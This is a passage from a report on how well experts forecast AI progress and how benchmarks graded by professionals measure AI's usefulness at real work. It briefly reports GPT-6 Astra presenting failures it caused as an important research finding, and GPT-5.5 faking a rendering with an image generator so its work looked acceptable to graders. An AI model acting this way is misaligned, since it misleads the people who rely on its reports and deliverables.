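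LEAP's panellists made their forecasts later that year, with more evidence available, but were less accurate about the same benchmark. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. A policy maker would have received quite different advice from the two groups, and could not have told from their credentials which to believe.

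### Predicting how much AI helps programmers

Benchmark forecasts always involve some guessing about future models. METR's trial with software developers avoids this problem because it measured how much time existing AI tools saved.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They completed 246 tasks.

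The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and asked them to predict the result. They offered each a payment of up to $50 or $100, less a deduction that grew with the square of the error. On a job that takes an hour without AI, the predictions and the result work out as follows:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|
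| Economists' prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' prediction | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

All three groups got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. The developers came closest, which suggests that knowing the job helped a little. The outside experts may have relied too much on published research. Two earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the experts' predictions were about halfway between the two.

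The developers' estimate after the trial is the most worrying of these figures because they were looking back on months of using the tools and still believed that AI had saved them time. They had predicted fairly well how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But a developer who finishes a job with AI never sees how long the same job would have taken without it, so developers have little chance to correct the mistake through experience.

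Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers already knew the code very well, the projects were very large, and the AI lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its work. The same tools might have saved time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is much less certain than the fact that the result differed from the predictions.

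### What the second trial changed

METR started another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence of how much the tools help.

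The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour jobs and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take six hours instead of seven, and the measured saving falls to 14%. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long each task had taken.

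METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The slowdown in the first trial therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. The developers' original prediction of a 24% saving lies within the later interval for those who returned, so they may have been right about where the tools were heading, although they were wrong to believe that the earlier tools had already saved them 20%.

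METR's researchers could no longer find enough people willing to do the work without AI. Elliott expects researchers to lose interest once AI masters a task, but METR's had not. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and questionnaires.

Questionnaires have the same problem that the first trial exposed. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller increases in value than any other group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, and sees this as one reason to doubt that the other groups' increases were as large as reported.

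### Too low on tests, too high at work?

Experts have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, though the AI Digest's respondents were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified and almost exactly right about two other benchmarks. Experts have not always overestimated AI's usefulness.

The second half depends largely on METR's first trial, and forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were often too low. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest's respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by then, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. But most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

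Sales and use don't measure time saved, however. A company may buy a tool because its programmers say it makes them faster, and METR's first trial shows that programmers can be wrong about that. So the revenue forecasts can be too low even when people overestimate how useful the tools are. The evidence on usefulness so far comes mostly from programmers, and from a small and unusually experienced group of them.

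AI specialists did somewhat better than superforecasters on the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, but LEAP has found only small differences since. Where the two groups disagree, the specialists usually expect more progress. An exception is time horizons, where the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median specialist. In METR's trial, the machine learning specialists' predictions were less accurate than the programmers' and no more accurate than the economists'. Knowledge of AI seems to help a little in predicting test scores, but these results give no sign that it helps in predicting what AI does for people in other jobs.

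### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

The direction of the errors also depends on which predictions are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and one had come true, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention because they are extreme, so a list of them will contain many overestimates, and anyone who read only this list would think that experts expect far too much.

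Deadlines create a different bias in forecasting tournaments. If an organiser asks whether something will happen by 2030, the answer can become "yes" at any time before then, but "no" has to wait until 2030. Suppose experts give ten events a 20% chance each, and exactly two of them happen, both in 2026. Anyone who checks the forecasts at the end of that year can score only those two, each with a squared error of 0.64, and will conclude that the experts were far too cautious. In 2030 the other eight can be scored, with an error of 0.04 each, and the average falls to 0.16, which is the lowest anyone could expect for events with a 20% chance.

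The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast gives a skewed picture of how accurate experts are, because it attracted attention when AI reached the level forecast for 2030 so early. The Olympiad question is also skewed, because it asked for the year of the first gold medal. The AI Digest's survey gives a fairer picture because it had a fixed date and reported every benchmark it had asked about. Its forecasts were among the most accurate.

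The outcomes of the questions are also correlated. If AI improves at reasoning in general, its scores in mathematics, programming and science all rise, and a forecaster who didn't expect the improvement will underestimate all of them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, adds that many of the results come from a few sources, and that some benchmarks changed between versions in ways that make their scores hard to compare. Four underestimates in one tournament are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

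### Tasks that seemed far out of reach

Elliott expects experts to agree about very hard tasks, and the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize, should have been a good example. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts made in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

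A year later, OpenAI's agents proved a result that settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Chivers, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, and by December AI had helped to solve several of the problems. Other researchers had been further off than LEAP's experts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

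The accuracy of LEAP's experts depends on how the organisers settle the question. If a proof is enough, the 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.81. If the question requires the prize itself, the error will probably be 0.01, because the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and OpenAI has said that it won't seek the prize. Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities mentioned this rule, so their forecasts were partly about how slowly committees work. Others argued that current AI lacked the creativity for such problems, and they were wrong however the question is settled.

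The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them thought there was at least a 50% chance of success by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. The optimists pointed out that mathematical proofs are easy to check and that AI was improving quickly at competition problems. The pessimists replied that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the best systems still failed more than 90% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

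A benchmark score near zero can mean that AI is years away from a task or only months away. Suppose the odds that a system solves a typical problem grow tenfold each year, starting from a success rate of 0.5%. The rate will be about 5% after one year, 33% after two and 83% after three. On a test with 50 problems, the first score will usually be zero. Scores stay low for most of the first two years, which seems to support the pessimists, even though the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Todd admits he missed this, and now thinks that a rise from 2% to 4% deserves as much attention as one from 10% to 20%.

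Some tasks that seemed far beyond AI still are. Radiologists still have jobs, and the OECD's experts may well have been right that AI could not give someone a perm. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof. An expert's judgement that AI cannot yet do a task is probably less likely to go out of date if the task requires manual skill or other people's consent.

Even if LEAP's experts were right in August 2025 that no AI system could solve a Millennium problem, that judgement would have been useful for about a year. Elliott's claim therefore holds better for what AI can do today than for how long that answer will stay true, and a college planning a three-year course needs to know both.

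## Real work graded by professionals

Researchers can test AI on work that has no single right answer, such as a floor plan, if professionals grade the results. Since 2025, several groups have built tests based on this idea. They collect jobs from professionals, give AI systems the same instructions and files, and compare the results with a professional's work or with standards that professionals set.

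### GDPval: blind comparison with a professional

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers took nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. They hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into test tasks.

Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product a professional delivered. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation for a customer. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times on average and asked for changes. The 1,320 tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

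People from the relevant occupation grade work on the published tasks by ranking unlabelled pieces, some by a person and some by AI. They consider style and layout as well as accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because some models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

When OpenAI released GDPval in autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic. Graders rated the model's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard lists a highest score of 79.9% on the public tasks.

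A score of 74% means that graders preferred the model's work to the professional's, or couldn't choose, in 74% of comparisons. It doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the tasks. A second professional who was as good as the first would win only about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so a model that scores a little above 50% is level with the professionals.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI asked other professionals to look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged the model's work "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% they preferred it to the professional's. In the rest, almost half, they judged it usable but weaker than the professional's.

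Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out when it saves time to try a model first. A professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. If the attempt is good enough with probability w, and the professional otherwise starts again, the expected time in minutes is:

T = M + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

Here M is the time the model takes, which is only a few minutes. Trying the model first saves time only if w is above about 27%. GPT-5, with w at 39%, made the professional 1.12 times as fast. The older GPT-4o, with w at 12.5%, slowed the professional down, although it produced work hundreds of times faster than a person.

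### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the test *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from 240 freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings and musical arrangements. They took the freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours.

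Three evaluators decide whether the AI's work meets the client's instructions at least as well as the freelancer's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards.

The best system at launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 projects, or 15.8%.

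Part of that rise is due to agents getting more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised each draft and sent it back for changes. The launch score therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do.

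### Agents' Last Exam: programs as graders

A group led by the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to test AI on realistic work without paying human graders. Their paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), describes 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, based on projects that took experts days or weeks. At launch in June 2026, 323 of the tasks still needed final checks.

Experts supply the instructions, the files and a reference result. Engineers then write a program that compares an AI system's output with the reference. The experts therefore decide before the test what counts as correct, such as how far a machine part may differ from the reference part. For a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the output.

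A program can check work only if someone can specify the result in advance. Sun and colleagues would reject, for example, the task "Design an RPG game with monsters". They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. But games studios mostly need people who can design new games.

The best system at launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its coding tool Codex, got full marks on 24.0% of the roughly 150 public tasks. It got full marks on 38% of tasks in the easiest of three groups and on none in the hardest.

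Later scores are higher, but some of the apparent progress since June probably comes from a change of tasks. On 147 public tasks from the first version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. On the revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists them at 43.4% and 42.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on the revised set, 45.9%.

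### Why 65% of a rubric can be a failure

Epoch AI tests AI on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over three real tasks to AI agents, and the agents failed at all of them. Epoch then built the Epoch Automation Reports, a larger collection of its regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results against the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to let AI do the task.

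*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which might have misled someone who read only the write-up.

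A good score can hide a serious fault in one of the office assistant's e-mail summaries. Suppose a thread of 40 e-mails concerns a customer's order, and the manager will read only the summary. The rubric lists 20 points the summary should contain, one of which is that the customer cancelled the order in the last e-mail. Summary A contains 19 of the points but omits the cancellation, while Summary B contains only ten, including the cancellation.

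| Scoring rule | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Every point counts equally | 95% | 50% |
| The cancellation counts ten times as much as any other point | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| The score is zero if the cancellation is missing | 0% | 50% |

Summary A leaves out the cancellation, so a manager who relies on it will send goods that nobody wants. Summary B has little detail, but it prevents that mistake. If every item has equal weight, A scores far higher. Even giving the cancellation a weight of ten only makes the scores equal, because A gets enough points from minor details to offset the omission.

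*Agents' Last Exam* often uses the rule in the last row. For example, a plan scores zero if a cutting tool would collide with the workpiece, however accurate the rest of the plan is. The rule works only if an expert has foreseen which faults would ruin the result. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, is less strict. Experts label each criterion essential, important or optional and give it a weight from 1 to 10.

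Long rubrics also make it hard to get everything right. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, chosen because professionals said they wanted to delegate such work. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, and the best of 36 models scored 45.9%. If a system met each of 36 criteria 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet all of them on only 2% of tasks. To complete half the tasks perfectly, it would have to meet each criterion 98% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together on the same tasks, so the drop is usually smaller, but an average of 90% can still leave a person with a lot to fix.

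In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch on 17 November, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's work, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The table adds *APEX-Agents*, a test from Mercor with 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports the best score at launch, and the latest score is from Mercor's leaderboard.

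| Test | Work | Standard | Grader | Best score at launch | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks, about 7 hours | As good as a professional's work | Professionals | 47.6% | 79.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours | As good as a freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | Trained evaluators | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours | Meets a rubric | AI model | 24.0% | 82.4% |
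| Agents' Last Exam | Projects that took days or weeks | Full marks | Mostly programs | 24.0% | 45.9% (revised tasks) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's regular tasks | Share of the employee standard | Graded by hand | 65% | 82% |

Task length explains less of the variation in scores than one might expect. In February 2026 the best score on *APEX-Agents* was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, although the APEX-Agents tasks were much shorter. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human working time rose. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. METR's time-horizon method depends on longer tasks being harder,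 so it doesn't work for this mixture of projects.

The type of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, 3D modelling and design, partly because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. AI models are weaker at such work, and many of them couldn't check whether their own drawings or games had come out right.

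Tests also differ in how much help they give. GDPval supplies everything the task needs and nothing else. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. *APEX-Agents* mixes the relevant documents with files from other projects. This is closer to what a worker would find on an ordinary office computer, and it may help explain its lower early scores.

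The effect of the pass mark is clearest when the same work gets two scores. On the revised *Agents' Last Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but full marks on only 45.9% of tasks. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers very different ideas about AI. GDPval is lenient in another way, because the model only has to match one person's work, even if that work was poor.

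### How far graders agree

In GDPval, agreement between two professionals who graded the same work averaged 71%. To calculate this, OpenAI counted a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between the two grades from 1. Two people choosing grades at random would average 56%, so the professionals did better than chance, but not by much.

A simplified calculation shows how such disagreement affects the scores. Ignore ties, and suppose that each comparison has a right answer, which every grader finds with probability q, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

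q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This makes q about 0.82. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only 82% of the votes, because graders would sometimes choose the worse piece. A model that was better on 90% of tasks would win 76%, and one that was better on 20% would win 31%. Graders' mistakes therefore pull scores towards 50%, and averaging more votes doesn't remove the effect.

Professionals may also disagree because their tastes differ, in which case no model could please them all. Either way, the highest score a model can realistically get on GDPval may be well below 100%. If graders still disagree as much as they did in 2025, the latest score of 79.9% could be close to that limit.

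The Remote Labor Index reports higher agreement, at 94.4%, but evaluators will agree on most projects if they reject almost all of them. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The real evaluators weren't choosing at random, because a majority of three such people would accept only about 0.3% of projects, and the real majority accepted 2.5% of Manus's. But their agreement about bad work doesn't show that they would agree about good work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI improves.

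Evaluators also had at most 20 minutes, and spent 11 on average, to judge projects that had taken freelancers about 29 hours. That is long enough to notice a missing video but perhaps not a wrong measurement on a floor plan. Evaluators will need more time as AI makes fewer obvious mistakes.

More careful grading takes more professional time. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across its 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours. The Remote Labor Index needs about 137 hours, with three evaluators each spending 11 minutes on each of 240 projects. *Agents' Last Exam* avoids most of this work, but at launch one pass through its public tasks still cost about $570 in model fees for GPT-5.5 in Codex and $2,400 for Fable 5 in Claude Code.

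### AI models as graders

OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval that agreed with professionals 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. It was less reliable when grading output from capable OpenAI models, possibly because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to rate output like their own more highly. OpenAI recommends human graders instead. Hong's November report found a similar bias in the models Epoch tested, which rated their own output above better work by people.

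The Center for AI Safety's experience is more worrying. It built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't.

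The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last. But an employer who believed its scores would expect two or three times as much acceptable work as the models produce. Adjusting the judge using older models didn't prevent this overestimate, because newer models were better at producing work that looks right.

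AI graders are probably more reliable with narrower questions. *APEX-Agents* has its AI judge check particular facts, such as whether a report contains the right figure, which Brand and Burnham consider reasonable. *Xpertbench* gives its judge examples of experts' grading. Neither method would catch a fault that the rubric's writers hadn't thought of.

### What happened when accountants took the test

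A low score for AI is hard to interpret unless people have tried the same tasks. Mercor hired 12 licensed junior accountants, averaging about five and a half years' experience, to do simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers and prepare its month-end accounts.

In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that the accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

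Mercor's experts designed the original tasks to make AI models fail, by hiding details that all affected the final result, so missing a single number could ruin a score. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and knew nothing about the company beyond its files. Their scores therefore don't show that accountants get almost two-thirds of their work wrong.

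Mercor has a business interest in this result too, because it benefits when people believe that training data built by experts makes AI better at professional work. Barton states the limits of the result, including that the tasks suited AI's strengths and left out talking to clients. With four tasks and 12 people, the study is good evidence that AI can beat accountants at this kind of careful searching, but weak evidence about accounting as a whole.

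The study also gives a reason to be careful with other low scores. A score of 30% on the same tasks would have put earlier models only slightly behind the junior accountants, but it might have looked like proof that AI was far behind the profession. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this mistake by comparing every result with a person's work. On the Remote Labor Index, even a second freelancer as good as the first would score below 100%, because some of their work would be worse than the original.

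### The tasks that designers still leave out

Tests based on real work include more tasks that are too hard for AI than Elliott's argument suggests. Most systems completed none of the 38 hardest public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, which kept them as targets for future systems. Scores on the Remote Labor Index were close to zero when it launched. It excluded projects based more on whether evaluators could grade them than on whether AI could do them.

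These tests can also measure progress among systems that fail. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, completed none of the hardest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* but earned 11% of the available credit. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare two AI systems' attempts and choose the one closer to success. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons even when almost none of their work was acceptable. Graders could see how far each system had got, although Elliott expected only expert judgement to be available for work so far beyond AI.

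Elliott's argument still holds for easy tasks. OpenAI had AI models flag proposed GDPval tasks that looked as if they would take only five minutes. *Agents' Last Exam* accepts only tasks that would take an expert substantial time. ByteDance told the experts writing for *Xpertbench* to produce tasks that few models would be likely to pass, and Mercor used AI models to help make the *APEX-Agents* tasks harder. A low score on such a test is partly due to its designers having found tasks that AI does badly.

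These benchmarks also omit work with other people. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, confidential personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management because they require a client or a team. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, *APEX-Agents* and the Remote Labor Index, the system gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. A freelancer who is unsure what a client wants can send a sketch and ask, which may be a large part of why the client is happy with the final version.

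Some results also take too long to appear for graders to judge them. The Remote Labor Index leaves out search engine optimisation, where the client has to wait to see whether more people find the website. Similarly, a professional can judge right away whether a lesson plan or hiring decision looks sensible, but has to wait to see whether it worked.

Epoch removed one task from its collection because AI had become good enough at it. Hong and colleagues explain that Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart in one try "most of the time", and that Epoch now partly automates this step. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but an office that wants to stop checking its charts still needs to know how often the AI fails.

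## Scales and job measures that combine tests with judgement

Professionals need about 2,000 hours to grade one AI model's work on GDPval's 220 public tasks. At that rate, grading a model on all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O*NET would take about 170,000 hours, and the model would be obsolete before they finished. Governments still want a figure for every occupation, so researchers combine existing tests with judgement about the tasks those tests don't cover.

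### What the early raters had to answer

Exposure measures estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Raters for the best-known early measures answered quite different questions.

Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers to judge whether whole occupations could be automated. According to *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025), Frey and Osborne concluded from these 70 labels that nearly half of American workers faced a high risk of automation. A yes-or-no label can't show that a machine could do half of a job, and most later researchers rated separate tasks or abilities instead.

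Felten, Raj and Seamans asked gig workers how closely each area of AI was related to each human ability. The answers show where progress in AI is likely to matter, but not what AI can do. Speech recognition, for example, can be closely related to listening and still be too poor for a court reporter to use.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), asked something more exact. Could a language model, alone or with other software, at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without making the result worse? People answered this for O*NET's tasks, and so did OpenAI's model GPT-4. The answers sorted the tasks into four classes:

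- E0: the model can't halve the time.
- E1: the model can halve it on its own.
- E2: it can do so only with extra software or access to an organisation's systems.
- E3: it can do so only if it can also deal with images.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, describe how these classes become a number. A task scores 1 if it is in E1 and 0 if it is in E0. Tasks in E2 and E3 get a score of δ (delta), which Eloundou and colleagues set at ½. Mouchel and colleagues then weight each task by its estimated share of working time:

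exposure of an occupation = sum of (share of working time × task score)

Suppose the office assistant spends 40% of the day summarising e-mails (E1), 40% updating the firm's customer database (E2) and 20% greeting visitors (E0). The assistant's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. This doesn't mean that AI will take over 60% of the job. A task can be in E1 even if a person still has to do the other half of the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) also points out that neither this measure nor Felten's records whether anyone has deployed AI or lost a job.

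These measures are now mainly of historical interest as descriptions of AI, though researchers still use their scores. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) notes that earlier measures of automation pointed to lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while recent ones give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. This change is partly due to better technology, but the raters were also answering a different question. Asking whether a machine could replace a worker would have produced a different list in any year from asking whether a chatbot could save that worker time.

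### One weight and 69 million workers

The assistant's exposure would be 0.4 if δ were 0 and 0.8 if δ were 1. Reports often count the workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, so changing δ can add every assistant in the country to the count or remove them all.

Mouchel and colleagues calculated how many American workers are above that line for different values of δ, using GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and new ratings by seven recent language models.

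| Credit for tasks in E2 and E3 (δ) | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4's ratings | Workers above 0.5, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With GPT-4's ratings, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57% depending on δ, even though the task labels stay the same. The choice of δ also determines whether the new ratings show more or fewer exposed workers than the old ones.

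Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value of δ, because it depends on how much credit we want to give to software that doesn't exist yet. That is true of a measure for today, but GPT-4's E2 labels were also a kind of forecast, and after three years some of that software does exist. The new raters had to imagine a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs, and six of the seven models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. An official could therefore publish the measure with δ at 0 to describe the present and again with δ at 1 to describe a possible future, rather than use ½, which describes neither very well.

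### Language models in place of expert raters

In 2023, GPT-4 rated the tasks without any evidence about them beyond its training, and it did not have to give reasons. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate every task twice. In the first round, the models received little more than the task, the occupation and the definitions of the classes. In the second, they also received news and research passages about AI and facts about working conditions. They then had to break the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes most of the time. The two rounds produced about 263,000 ratings, five times as many as the ILO collected from Polish workers.

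The extra material in the prompt cut the number of workers above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Both rounds used the same models, class definitions and jobs, so the whole difference came from the change in the prompt.

Mouchel and colleagues compared the ratings with records of which tasks people do with Claude. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed, its scores ranked a task that people use Claude for above one that they don't 54% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than the 50% expected from random scores. The new ratings did so 64% to 67% of the time, a real improvement, though some of it comes from having finer scores.

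Claude's usage records are an imperfect check, because a lawyer may use a specialised legal product that leaves no trace in them. They also count a task only if GPT-4 had rated it as exposed, so a task that GPT-4 wrongly put in E0 shows no use, however often people ask Claude to do it. A wider comparison of ratings with use is less demanding, because it requires only one task in a job with about 20. *GPTs are GPTs* also has labels from human raters. By those labels, 93% of 872 occupations contain at least one exposed task, while AI already carries out at least one task in 64% of them, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026).

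Adding the news and research passages mostly lowered the scores the models gave. It didn't improve their ranking of tasks, although it brought the averages for occupations a little closer to recorded use. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects had a similar weakness. It ranked systems in nearly the right order but passed two or three times as much of their work as it should have. Language models therefore seem more useful for deciding which of two tasks is more exposed than for estimating how many workers are exposed.

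Mouchel and colleagues also produced a version that weights the seven models to fit records of Claude use. About 92% of the tasks in those records show no use, so the fit gives the most weight to whichever model gives the lowest ratings, and Qwen3 alone got half the weight. Court reporters have an exposure of 0.21 in this version, compared with 0.96 in GPT-4's ratings, while paralegals have 0.86, compared with 0.53.

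Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. Three of the seven models descend from the Qwen family, and all seven learned about AI from text written before they were trained. Adding more human experts doesn't remove their shared errors either, but experts can at least try the latest system before they answer.

Language models are also starting to shape how jobs are described. O*NET lists a December 2025 report on a "hybrid artificial intelligence-expert method" for rating the work styles that occupations require. If one model helps describe a job and another then rates how well AI could do it, a mistake they both make will be hard to notice.

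### The OECD's nine scales

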